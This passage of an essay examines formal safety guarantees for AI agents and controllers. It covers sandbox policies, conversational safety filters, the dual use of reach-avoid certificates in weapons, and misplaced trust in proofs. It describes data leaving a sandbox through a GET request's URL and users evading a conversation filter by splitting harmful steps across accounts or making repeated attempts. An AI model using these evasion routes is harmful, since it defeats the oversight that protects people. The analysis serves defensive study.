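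The answer to the question about data leaving the sandbox depends on what the constraints count as a write. The agent can put a customer's phone number into the web address of a GET request as a search term. The server's owner then receives the number, although the agent has only "read" a page. The question covers this case only if its constraints treat a GET request as a way for data to leave.

Permission proofs reduce the risk that an agent has more access than its owner realises, but the agent can still misuse the access it is supposed to have. An agent with permission to edit a company's accounts can enter false figures, and one with permission to send emails can send cruel or misleading ones. The proof also covers only the policy, so the supervisor program that enforces it may still contain a bug.

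AI agents increasingly write such policies. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a tool, also based on Z3, for rules written in its Common Expression Language. Google is concerned that an agent may fit a policy to the existing tests, so that the policy passes them but fails on untested inputs. A proof covers all inputs, but someone independent of the agent still has to decide what the policy should achieve.

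A query about single actions can miss harm that takes several steps. Suppose an agent may save files in a folder, and another program copies that folder to a public website every night. The agent never sends anything out, but whatever it saves becomes public. To rule this out, an engineer needs a model of the whole workflow, with a state and rules for how the state changes. In Lean, one could prove that no message leaves before a person has approved it, by showing that this is true at the start and that every possible step keeps it true. The AI appears in the model only as a source of arbitrary requests. The theorem would rule out unapproved messages, but a tired employee could still approve a harmful one.

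So far, such models have proved useful for finding bugs. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads the programming tool Claude Code at Anthropic, had a Claude model formalise the company's toolkit for building agents, mostly in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions, errors that depend on which of two operations happens first. In an agent, a race condition could let a command change after a person approves it but before it runs. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the result but add that such a run does not yet establish that the code is correct.

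### Safety filters for conversations

Control engineers often leave the main controller alone and add a *safety filter*, which changes an action only when the action would bring the machine too close to danger. Many filters use a control barrier function h, which is positive at safe states and zero or negative at unsafe ones. As with the polynomial of Wu and colleagues, h may shrink by at most a fixed fraction per step, so a run that starts safe stays safe. Some researchers have proposed filters of this kind for conversational AI, which requires a counterpart for each part of the control problem:

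| | Car in its lane | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position, heading and speed | The text so far, or the numbers inside the network that represent it |
| Action | Steering angle | The assistant's next word or reply |
| Disturbance | Wind and ruts | The user's next message |
| Unsafe set | Positions outside the lane | Conversations in which the assistant has given, say, usable instructions for a weapon |
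| Dynamics | The physics of the car | How each reply and message changes the state |

If the state is the text, the dynamics are known exactly, because each message is added to the end, whereas any model of a car is approximate. An assistant can also refuse at any point, so the filter always has a safe action available, at least for harms that consist of what the assistant writes.

Unlike a check on individual replies, the filter can account for harm that builds up across replies. Suppose a dangerous recipe has five steps and is useless unless all five are known. Each step might pass for ordinary chemistry, so a program that judges every reply separately could let all of them through. Let k be the number of steps the assistant has disclosed and h = 5 − k. A filter that blocks any reply that would bring h to zero allows at most four steps, however the user arranges the questions.

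This proof is trivial, but its assumptions are hard to meet. The filter has to recognise each step in any wording, language or code. Its count k also has to include every step the assistant has already given the user, but a user who has four steps can open a new conversation from another account, where k is zero again, and ask for the fifth. To prevent that, the state would have to include everything the assistant has told anyone who might cooperate with this user.

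Developers would have to train a neural network to estimate how close a conversation is to the unsafe set. If the state consists of the numbers inside the language model, they would also need a learned model of how those numbers change from turn to turn. The guarantee would be statistical at best, and users could look for conversations unlike the training data. If the filter missed one disguised request in a thousand, independently each time, someone who made a thousand attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

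Filters could be more useful for agents that act on other software, where refusing to act is not always safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's database may leave it unusable. A filter that looks ahead could ensure that the agent can still either finish the move or undo it. The unsafe set can be precise in this case, for instance every state in which a record exists in neither the old database nor the new one.

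When the danger is persuasion, the state and dynamics of a conversation cannot be specified this precisely. An assistant can gradually talk someone into a ruinous investment without any single sentence being false or forbidden. The relevant state includes what the person believes, which the filter cannot measure, and the dynamics include how they will respond to the next argument.

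## Dual use: the same guarantee for a different purpose

Engineers normally use safety guarantees to prevent harm, but the same guarantees also work for machines built to cause it. A proof that a drone will reach its destination without crashing is as useful to an attacker as to a courier. Methods with both uses are called *dual-use*, a term with two common meanings.

In arms control and export control, a dual-use technology is one with both civilian and military uses. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, trace the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which used it in the 1990s to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. Righetti and Boulanin define it more broadly as any technology that its developers intend for a good or harmless purpose but that may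 also cause unintended harm.

The two meanings overlap only partly. A controller for an army's supply trucks has a military use even if the trucks only deliver food. A burglar who uses a drone to look for open windows does harm without military involvement. Export rules mostly follow the arms-control meaning, but the wider meaning matters more for deciding whether a method does more good than harm.

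### What the theorem leaves open

The reach-avoid theorem of Žikelić and colleagues requires that the target and unsafe sets do not overlap and that they are measurable, a technical condition that allows probabilities to be assigned to them. The other assumptions concern the model and the certificate, and none of the assumptions depends on what the sets represent.

Two control problems with the same model, controller, starting set, target set and unsafe set therefore have the same certificates. Suppose a delivery drone must get within five metres of a customer in a courtyard without touching the buildings, and a function V proves that it succeeds with probability at least 99 per cent. If an attacker flies the same drone at a victim standing in the same place, V also proves that the attack succeeds with probability at least 99 per cent.

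The software that searches for certificates takes the two sets as inputs, so a user who wants a controller for a different purpose can enter different sets.

On the line of numbered positions, for example, a saboteur might want the vehicle to go from 3 to 7 without reaching 0. The original controller reaches 7 first in only 0.38 per cent of runs, but the saboteur can train a controller that moves towards 7 with probability 0.8 and use V(x) = 3^(3−x), the mirror image of the original certificate. V is 1 at the start and 27 at position 0, and it falls on average by the same factor as before, so it certifies success with probability at least 26/27, or 96.3 per cent.

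A moving target makes the proof harder. If it wanders at random, the engineer can add its position to the state and its movements to the disturbance. If it dodges according to a known rule, the engineer can include that rule in the dynamics f. An intelligent opponent follows no known rule, so the proof must cover every move the opponent could make, and such a proof may not exist. It is therefore easier to guarantee reaching a waiting customer than an opponent who resists, but many possible victims do not know that they need to resist.

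### Direct reuse of the method

*MSMAR-RL*, a 2025 conference paper by Zhao, Zhao and Li, applies reach-avoid theory to simulated "combat games" between fast drones. The paper describes the aim of such games as getting the opponent "within own firing range" without becoming a target. In the experiments, the pursuer reaches its target set when it comes within 300 metres of the opponent and enters the failure set when it comes within 1,000 metres of an obstacle.

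The pursuer's controller resembles the Simplex architecture. One policy chases the opponent, a neural network estimates the danger several steps ahead, and a recovery policy takes control when the estimate is too high. The pursuer caught its opponent in 61.9 per cent of games with or without this safeguard. The safeguard cut the share of time steps spent too close to an obstacle from 13.7 to 1.0 per cent, but raised the average time to catch the opponent from 49 to 87 seconds.

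Zhao and colleagues call their framework "zero-constraint-violation", but only 81 per cent of games were free of violations. Their theory is for systems without randomness and does not use supermartingales. They cite a paper on certified reach-avoid methods that Žikelić co-wrote, but only as background. The example therefore shows that reach-avoid specifications suit pursuit, but not that anyone has put a probabilistic certificate into a weapon. Zhao and colleagues state that their work is strictly for civilian purposes, such as intercepting unauthorised drones, but the target set would be the same if the pursuer then fired a missile instead of a net.

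The evidence for reuse is stronger for ordinary robotics software. Righetti and Boulanin give several examples:

- ROS, an open collection of robotics software that its developers intended for civilian purposes, now has a military version, ROS-M.
- Ukrainian drone makers widely use Betaflight, open-source flight software, in drones that destroy themselves on impact.
- The Islamic State and other armed groups have used commercial drones and open-source software for attacks.

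These programs already fly or steer real machines, so a new user has little left to build. The pendulum controllers and two-variable test problems in the certificate literature are much further from a working weapon.

The US military has nevertheless paid for some of this research. In the paper that introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale, Žikelić and colleagues acknowledge sponsorship from the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Air Force's Artificial Intelligence Accelerator, as well as the European Research Council, the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme, Schmidt Futures and the consulting company Capgemini. The Air Force's sponsorship is not evidence that it has used the method in a weapon or intended to. The method could also be useful to it for flying cargo, rescuing people and keeping its own aircraft from crashing.

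### Making a weapon reliable enough to use

A harmful machine that often fails may never be deployed. Research that makes it dependable can therefore contribute to harm, even if the research has nothing to do with aiming or explosives.

*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure for deciding whether a trained controller is ready for use. The US Army funded the work under a contract for methods of verification and assurance in "Armaments Systems". The procedure runs from written requirements through training and evaluation to installation in the finished system. The evaluation stage deliberately worsens conditions, for example by adding sensor noise, delaying inputs or hiding part of the state.

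In the demonstration, a drone had to navigate while keeping a minimum distance from obstacles. It succeeded in every run under normal conditions, in 90 per cent of runs with a new type of obstacle, and in 55 per cent in heavy wind. After Senczyszyn and colleagues added wind to the training, the success rate in wind rose to 95 per cent. These are test results, and the presentation lists formal verification as future work. A probabilistic certificate would suit this procedure, since wind is a random disturbance and keeping a minimum distance is a safety specification.

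Military rules also create a demand for evidence of reliability. The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and most recently updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A full section of the directive covers verification, validation, testing and evaluation. "Verification" here can mean any check that a system meets its requirements, including a test. Senior officials must also review autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, unless a weapon meets specific exemptions (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023).

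DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews. The deadline fell in early September, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force. One aim, which Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if a revision compressed testing and verification.

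A bill in Congress, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), would set requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons. A Senate committee has approved text that would turn the directive's review process into law and set criteria for verification and testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon's testing office would have to ensure that the weapons work as expected against opponents who adapt. The same year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A narrower measure, the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, is already law and deals with notification when the department waives the directive's requirements.

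Military interest in autonomy is growing. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on plans for a new command that the defence secretary had proposed two months earlier. If the command has to choose among many learned controllers, methods that quickly produce evidence of reliability will become more valuable to it. A strict verification rule would then delay a weapon's entry into service, and a faster proof method would shorten that delay.

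### People outside the specification

A guarantee can also protect a machine's operator while putting other people in danger. Suppose a bystander is at position 1 on the line. The vehicle moves one place at a time, so it must pass through position 1 to reach its target at 0. The original certificate guarantees that the vehicle arrives with probability at least 98.8 per cent, so it also guarantees at least that probability of hitting the bystander. The proof is correct, but the engineer did not include position 1 in the unsafe set.

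In larger systems, leaving people out of the model makes verification require less computation. The unsafe set is a set of states, so it can depend on a bystander's position only if that position is part of the state. Each person moving on the ground adds at least two state variables, which multiplies the number of grid points by at least 10,000 if the grid has 100 points per axis. An engineer whose verifier can barely handle the drone alone has a strong practical reason to leave out the people below it.

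Zhao and colleagues' failure set contains only states in which the pursuer is too close to an obstacle. It does not include people under the two drones or debris from a collision between them. This is a reasonable simplification for a simulated game, but if the same specification were used for a real interception over a city, "safe" would mean only that the pursuer did not get too close to an obstacle.

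The proof also does not cover the choice of target. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, writes that two AI systems deployed in Gaza, Lavender and Gospel, automated target selection and led to a significant civilian death toll. A reach-avoid certificate for an aircraft that attacked such targets would take the target set as given, so it could show that the aircraft would reach the chosen building but not whether the people inside were combatants.

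Civilian machines can have a milder form of the same problem. A delivery company might certify that its drones avoid buildings, power lines and each other, without covering the noise they make over people's gardens. A security company might certify that its patrol robot never falls down the stairs, without limiting how hard it can push a person. Such omissions may be deliberate, or they may happen because nobody represented the affected people when the engineers wrote the specification.

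### The case in favour

Verification can prevent some weapons accidents. Gallego's letter describes the 2023 directive as ensuring that autonomous weapons work as intended, stay within geographical limits, can be shut down and withstand manipulation by an opponent. A geographical limit is easy to write as a safety specification in which every position outside the permitted area is unsafe. A proof that a drone stays inside that area could save the lives of people nearby. Gallego warns that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm.

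International law also demands some reliability, since the laws of war prohibit weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military target. The AI Now Institute, a strong critic of military AI, says there is no evidence that current systems meet even basic standards of safety engineering, and therefore argues for a moratorium until rigorous evidence exists. On this view, the lack of verification is part of the harm, and refusing to work on verification does not necessarily make anyone safer.

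However, evidence that a weapon is reliable can lead commanders to use it more often, so fewer accidents per attack may not mean fewer accidents overall. Suppose a drone hits a bystander in 10 per cent of attacks, so its commanders use it only ten times a year. It then hits one bystander a year on average. If a verified version hits a bystander in 1 per cent of attacks but commanders use it 500 times a year, the average rises to five. With these invented figures, verification reduces the average only if use grows by less than a factor of ten.

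General mathematics also does little to help any particular misuse. Ville's inequality has been public since the 1930s, and militaries built guided missiles long before neural certificates existed. Righetti and Boulanin note that a theoretical paper is less "misuse ready" than a mature software package because a malicious user has to do more work to apply it. Full proofs of neural certificates cannot yet handle even a simple model of a drone, and a terrorist attacking a crowd with a drone would not need a proof that it will arrive with 99 per cent probability.

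This is a good argument about the theorem and today's small examples. It gets weaker as researchers turn the theory into convenient software for realistic aircraft, and it applies less to a military, which has engineers to adapt the method and rules that reward proof. The most likely harm is therefore that certificates help a well-funded organisation approve a weapon sooner or use it more widely, though they could also show that the weapon is unfit for use.

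### Alignment as a dual-use technology

Ball and Hackemann (2026) similarly argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that alignment methods are "purpose-agnostic tools". A developer who can train a language model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions can also train it to refuse questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

A developer can intervene at three points. Filtering the training data removes knowledge from the model but requires enormous resources. Further training changes the model's behaviour and requires fewer resources. Hidden instructions and output filters require few resources and are easy to change, but they leave the model's knowledge intact.

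Ball and Hackemann give evidence of misuse at each point. Chinese companies reportedly filter politically sensitive material out of training data. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, roughly half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists also saw the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. In the United States, changes to the hidden instructions of Elon Musk's Grok apparently moved its answers towards his political views.

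Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop, because unaligned systems also cause serious harm. They acknowledge that governments can censor in other ways, such as by banning a model outright, and that courts in liberal democracies can prevent some abuses.

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual tasks. Such an AI might take control from people if its aims differ from theirs. If it reliably follows a particular group's aims, that group might use it to dominate everyone else. Progress on alignment could therefore reduce the danger of an AI takeover while increasing the danger of misuse by people.

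They deny that this trade-off follows from the meaning of alignment, since an AI could be aligned with everyone whose interests count morally. But they think it is plausible in practice, because many alignment techniques give whoever has access to a system fine control over its behaviour. A company might align a model with everyone's interests, and a government that obtained the model could then use the same techniques to change the model's aims.

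An engineer writing a controller's specification can include harm to any person in the unsafe set, and the mathematics doesn't require leaving anyone out. But another engineer with the same software can remove harm to some people from the set and search for a new certificate.

The analogy breaks down in several places. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that without any alignment, people could hardly use a general AI for a catastrophic plan because they could not direct it. A drone needs no certificate before somebody can direct it at a crowd. If the controller is frozen during the search, the certificate does not even change what the drone does. It only tells people how reliably the drone does it. (When the software trains the controller and the certificate together, it can improve the drone as well.)

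In this respect, certificates resemble research on robustness, which tries to keep an AI system's behaviour stable under unfamiliar or hostile inputs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that robustness may be an exception to the trade-off, because it can prevent users from manipulating a system and does not directly give the system new aims. This reasoning is not reassuring when the machine's original purpose is harmful, because making an attack drone robust to wind and jamming makes it more effective at attacking.

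A change to one popular chatbot can affect what millions of people read, while a certificate covers only one controller in one model of one machine, so anyone who wants to reuse the method has to supply new dynamics and repeat the search. A controller that maps positions to steering angles also cannot recognise a harmful request, which a sufficiently capable AI system might refuse.

Controllers are easier to oversee than language models in one way, because their specifications are explicit. An inspector with the necessary access can read which states count as unsafe and ask why none of them involves a person. A language model's values are spread across its training data, parameters and hidden instructions, so Ball and Hackemann propose new benchmarks for detecting censorship from the outside.

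### Openness and other responses

Righetti and Boulanin see many options for robotics researchers between full publication and secrecy, and do not propose that they stop publishing. Researchers can leave out problematic details, release work in stages, give access only to people they have checked, or limit what a public version can do. Licences can also forbid certain uses, and the robot maker Boston Dynamics already prohibits customers from arming its general-purpose robots.

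To choose among these measures, Righetti and Boulanin suggest scoring the likelihood and the severity of misuse from 1 to 3 and multiplying the scores. A new theorem about supermartingales might score 1 for likelihood and 3 for severity, giving 3 out of 9. A tested program that produces certified controllers for a common attack drone might score 3 for both, giving 9. The scores are rough and partly subjective, so they recommend involving people with different views. They also want researchers to weigh the risk against the benefits of publication.

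Their roadmap for robotics has four parts: teaching students about responsible research, rewarding researchers who assess risks, restricting the spread of high-risk material, and agreeing on red lines. Biology already has some of these practices. The preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv screen submissions for dangerous material, but robotics has no comparable system.

Each measure has limits when applied to certificates. A licence restrains a company that fears a lawsuit, but not an armed group. Anyone with the source code can delete a geographical limit built into flight software. Outsiders need the controller, the model and the specification to check a certificate, so keeping these secret would leave the public to trust the developer's word.

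It makes sense to publish general theorems, proof checkers and results on simple test problems, and to control access to finished controllers for machines that could easily serve as weapons. The difficult cases are in between, such as a general program that produces certified controllers for many kinds of drone. Staged release would give its developers time to look for misuse, but it would not help once the full version was public.

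Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung place more weight on governance than on technical restrictions. They recommend independent risk assessments before deployment, liability for harm, checks on customers and efforts to slow competitive races. They think such measures can reduce the risk from misaligned AI without increasing the risk of misuse. For certified controllers, governance could also address specifications that omit bystanders, which restrictions on publication cannot. A buyer or regulator could require every specification to list the people a machine might harm and to justify leaving any of them out of the unsafe set. Independent reviewers could then check the list before deployment. The Senate committee's proposed record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses would help them find people missing from the list.

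## How a guarantee can create unjustified trust

A specification that covers everyone a machine might harm can still mislead people who read only a summary of it. *Misplaced assurance* is confidence in a system beyond what its guarantee supports. It differs from a false proof, such as the Lean proof about the Collatz conjecture, because the proof may be entirely correct. The mistake comes afterwards, when somebody draws a conclusion that the theorem does not support. No proof checker can catch this mistake, because nobody asks it to check that conclusion.

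Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is required to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it keeps emptying its container and cleaning up the same dirt. A proof that it meets this requirement would be correct. They add that nobody can prove the requirement itself is desirable, because "desirable" has no separate formal definition.

### From "at least 99 per cent" to "safe"

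Suppose an engineer has a certificate for a delivery drone. Each row of the table repeats the claim with one more part left out.

| Claim | Newly left out | What a listener may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "From any starting point in the depot, in wind that follows our model, version 3 reaches the courtyard without touching a mapped building, with probability at least 99 per cent" | Nothing | |
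| "In wind that follows our model, version 3 reaches the courtyard without touching a mapped building" | The probability | It never hits a building |
| "Version 3 reaches the courtyard without touching a mapped building" | The model | It can fly in a storm |
| "Version 3 flies safely to the courtyard" | The specification | It avoids people and power lines |
| "Our drones are verified safe" | The scope | The proof covers every drone, route and later version |

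Nobody has to lie at any stage. Each writer may simply be shortening the previous text.

The shortening can start in the research paper itself. Cheng, Tang and Yang (2025), in *Safe and Stable Control via Lyapunov-Guided Diffusion Models*, train a function V that should fall over time and be above a level c only at unsafe states. Their introduction describes the resulting control sequence as "guaranteed to be safe and stable", and a table that compares methods gives theirs a tick for each property. Their theorem is more limited. It assumes that some action makes V fall fast enough everywhere outside a region of volume less than ε, and concludes that

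V(x(t)) ≤ e^(−rt) · V(x(0)) + M · ε^(1/n),

where n is the number of state variables, and r and M are positive constants. Because of the last term, V can rise above c without contradicting the theorem, so a run that starts near the edge of the safe set may briefly leave it. If ε is 0.0001, this term is 0.01·M with two state variables but 0.46·M with twelve.

### Reading the number

A controller certified to succeed with at least 90 per cent probability could fail as often as one run in ten, though its true failure rate may be far lower. Someone who takes the 90 per cent as an estimate may therefore reject a good controller. Someone choosing between controllers certified at 90 and 95 per cent may pick the second, although the first may be safer and have a looser certificate.

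The bound also depends on the machine's current position. If disturbances push the vehicle on a line out to position 6, its bound falls from 98.8 to 66.7 per cent. A supervisor who still relies on the 98.8 per cent figure then trusts the vehicle too much.

A high success probability for one run can lead people to overestimate the chance that many runs will all succeed. A fleet of a thousand drones that each make ten flights a day completes 10,000 runs in a day. If each run independently succeeds with probability at least 99.99 per cent, the guaranteed probability that they all succeed is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 per cent. The chance of at least one failure may therefore be as high as 63 per cent. To keep it below 1 per cent, each run would need a success probability of about 99.9999 per cent, which Badings and colleagues certified for tasks with two state variables.

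Airliners must meet a much stricter limit. US and European regulators require catastrophic system failures to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance puts at about one per billion flight hours. If a certified run lasts one minute, a success probability of 99.9999 per cent allows up to 60 failures per million hours, which is 60,000 times the aviation limit. The comparison is rough, because an unsafe set may include minor events, and aircraft often meet the limit by combining several less reliable systems.

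### How people read claims of proof

Carreira, Mendes and colleagues noted in *Exploring Usable Security to Improve the Impact of Formal Verification* (2021) that nobody had yet studied how formal verification affects people's use of a product. Researchers have since run several such studies, mostly about software.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest some of it. A quarter had a human adviser. The rest had an automated one with either no quality claim, a certificate from the German testing company TÜV, or a statement that its correct functioning "has been formally proven".

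| Automated adviser | Trust (1–5) | Feeling of understanding the adviser (1–5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality claim | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 |
| Certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 |
| Formally proven | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 |

Only the differences in participants' feeling of understanding were statistically significant. That feeling may be a mild form of misplaced assurance, since the claim of proof did not explain how the adviser chose investments. But the lack of a significant difference in trust counts against the idea that people believe whatever comes with a proof. However, the money was imaginary, and Tausch and colleagues suggest that participants may not have understood what formal verification means.

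Participants then learned that their investment had either gained 10 per cent a year or lost 3 per cent. On a seven-point scale, they rated the adviser's dependability at 4.9 on average after a gain and 3.4 after a loss. The outcome influenced them much more than the proof did, although the text also attributed the outcome to market conditions.

In *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes (2025) found a clearer case of users overestimating what had been verified. Ten people used a password manager that used a green icon to mark certain features as formally verified. Three thought the whole product was verified, and one explained, "I saw the icon in several places".

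In their separate survey of 200 people, 86.5 per cent said they would be more willing to use a password manager that was "mathematically correct", with features as trustworthy as a mathematical proof. But 76.5 per cent said the same of one approved by the "Password Manager Security Group", which the researchers had invented. The survey measured only what people said they would do, and most respondents agreed with every attractive feature on the list.

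Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (*In seal we trust?*, 2024) found that seals of approval generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, although trust rose among those who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants wanted verification most, even though verification seals were the ones they understood least.

Only one of these studies concerns driving. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI. The wording did not affect how people judged three driving scenarios. "Trustworthy" did raise ratings of the software's ease of use and benevolence, but these were two of thirteen comparisons, and Dorsch and Deroy had predicted neither effect, so both may be due to chance.

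None of these studies tested the effect of describing a car, a drone or any other physical machine as "verified", or asked people what they understand by "at least 99 per cent".

Engineers can misjudge specifications too. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 capture-the-flag set-ups, with a specification for one team's plans written in signal temporal logic. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it.

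Participants chose correctly 45 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. They usually judged valid specifications correctly but misjudged most of those that allowed the team to lose. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods scored higher, but they were as confident when wrong as when right.

This is a serious weakness, because approving the specification is one of the main tasks left to people when software finds and checks the proof. The participants were new to this particular task, though, and trained reviewers might do better.

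### Following a machine that fails

People can rely too much on a machine even without hearing about any proof. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* describes an experiment in which 26 people first interacted with a robot in an ordinary situation, and half of them watched it guide people badly. Minutes later, when a fire alarm sounded and artificial smoke appeared, all 26 followed the robot.

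This striking result comes from a small group. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), which continues this line of research, notes that it is hard to stage a convincing emergency when people know they are in an experiment. Some participants may have assumed that the researchers would not lead them into danger.

Over-reliance has also contributed to deaths outside the laboratory. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and that Uber had not done enough to keep drivers from becoming complacent about the automation.

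A certificate could plausibly make such complacency worse. In *Blending Controllers via Multi-Objective Bandits*, Gohari, Djeumou and colleagues (2020) developed an algorithm that switches between a cautious controller and a better-performing one. They warn that safer systems may increase over-reliance, and that users should expect "a lower chance of safety hazards and not an elimination" of them. They did not test experimentally whether over-reliance increases.

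Trust in a guarantee can also change people's behavior in ways that make the proof's assumptions false. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) lists human adaptation to automated systems as a challenge for formal methods. Suppose a proof assumes that the driver takes over within five seconds of a warning. A driver who starts reading a book because the car is verified may take longer.

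### More runs, higher speed, less supervision

As with the attack drone in the earlier example, wider use can cancel the benefit of a guarantee. Suppose a delivery drone has an accident on 2 flights in 10,000, and its operator makes 10,000 flights a year. A verified controller halves the risk, and the regulator responds by allowing three times as many flights:

| | Accidents per 10,000 flights | Flights a year | Expected accidents a year |
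|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 10,000 | 2 |
| After | 1 | 30,000 | 3 |

Accidents rise by half, although every flight is safer than before. Whether this is bad depends on what the 20,000 extra flights replace. If they replace van deliveries that have 3 accidents per 10,000, they prevent 6 van accidents, and the combined total of van and flight accidents falls from 8 to 3. The total falls as long as the van rate is above 0.5 per 10,000. If the extra flights replace nothing, their benefits have to justify one more accident a year. Bringing blood to remote hospitals might justify it, but bringing coffee a few minutes sooner probably would not.

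An operator may also use a safer controller to go faster. The energy of a collision grows with the square of the speed, so driving 41 per cent faster doubles the energy. If a new controller halves the number of collisions and harm is proportional to energy, this increase in speed cancels the benefit. The certificate also no longer applies unless it covers the new speed.

Reduced supervision can outweigh the safety gained from a verified controller. Suppose a robot makes a dangerous mistake on one run in 1,000, and an attentive supervisor stops it in time nine times out of ten. One run in 10,000 then ends in an accident. A verified controller halves the mistakes to one in 2,000, but the supervisor now pays less attention and catches only half of them. The accident rate rises to one run in 4,000, two and a half times the original rate. The supervisor would have to catch at least 80 per cent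 of the mistakes for the robot to be as safe as before.

These figures are invented, and none of the studies described here measured whether a certificate changes how people use a machine. The figures still show that a regulator should ask for both the certified probability for one run and the expected number of accidents under the new conditions of use, including any changes in speed and supervision.

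### Stating and checking the claim

The simplest remedy is to keep the assumptions next to the claim. For the drone, a label might read: "In the winds we tested for, at most 1 flight in 100 is expected to hit a mapped building or miss its destination. This figure does not cover people, power lines or cranes." Carreira and colleagues (2021) likewise warn developers not to overstate formal guarantees and to make sure users understand that a verified product may still be vulnerable. The later survey's phrase "as trustworthy as a mathematical proof" does not meet this standard, because it applies the certainty of the proof to the product.

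A clear label may still not be enough, since plain English did not help the participants in the capture-the-flag experiment. Siu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers examples of the behaviour a specification allows, and asking them which of several specifications is valid instead of whether a particular one is. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean and checks them. When students doubted a proof, a mark showing that the whole proof was verified did not immediately make them more confident. Their confidence rose as they checked that each translated step expressed what they had meant. Checking each step is a better basis for trust, but it takes time and requires a reader who understands the subject.

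A *safety case* makes the certificate one part of a wider argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Six UK industries already use safety cases, and the paper adapts the method to advanced AI. The developer first describes the whole system and where it will operate, then lists the unacceptable outcomes and justifies the assumptions about the setting. Next, the developer assesses each part separately, and finally how the parts could cause harm together.

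For a drone, the certificate would support one claim about the controller. Suppose it guarantees that the chance of a crash is at most 0.01 per cent when its assumptions hold, and the evidence shows that they hold on at least 99 per cent of flights. The overall chance of a crash could then be as high as 1.01 per cent. Improving the certificate a hundredfold, to 0.0001 per cent, would lower this limit only to about 1.0001 per cent. A safety case makes it clear that the engineers would do better to study the wind, the sensors and the people below.

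Guidance for machine learning in vehicles and aircraft also calls for a wide range of evidence. UL 4600, a US standard for self-driving vehicles first published in 2020, requires a safety case but does not prescribe formal verification. The European aviation regulator's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers the training data, the training process, the finished model and the collection of safety data in service. A certificate could contribute to either assessment but not replace it.

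A safety case can create misplaced assurance because the developer who writes it wants permission to deploy the system. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators also review a *risk case*, which argues that the system is dangerous. They also want stricter probability limits for worse outcomes, and approvals that last for a fixed period and can be extended only after a new assessment. *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI* warns that technical correctness without public understanding could become "certification theater". It proposes involving the people affected in verification and including their values in what engineers prove.

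Many people would accept a seal of approval from a body that does not exist, so independent reviewers need real authority as well as a seal. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep investigating after deployment and revoke approval if new evidence invalidates the safety case.

Failure counts from service can provide such evidence, alongside the run-time monitors described earlier. Suppose a certificate permits a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 independent runs, and an auditor decides in advance to review the first 10,000. If the certificate's assumptions hold, the probability of four or more failures is at most about 2 per cent, so seeing that many gives the auditor good reason to suspend approval and look for a false assumption. A record with no failures is weaker evidence, because a system with a true failure rate of 3 in 10,000, three times the permitted maximum, still has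 a 5 per cent chance of producing one.

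## The claim that safety guarantees can do no harm

Some researchers who prove machines safe see no way their work could harm society. In the last sentence of the conclusion to their paper introducing the reach-avoid supermartingale, Žikelić and colleagues write that they are "not aware of any potential negative societal impacts", reasoning that AI safety and formal verification aim to keep systems from behaving in undesirable ways. But a certificate can be as useful to an attacker as to a courier, and a correct proof can mislead people who rely on it. Žikelić and colleagues may simply not have thought of these effects, but their argument would also excuse almost all safety researchers from looking for harm.

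### Impact statements in later papers

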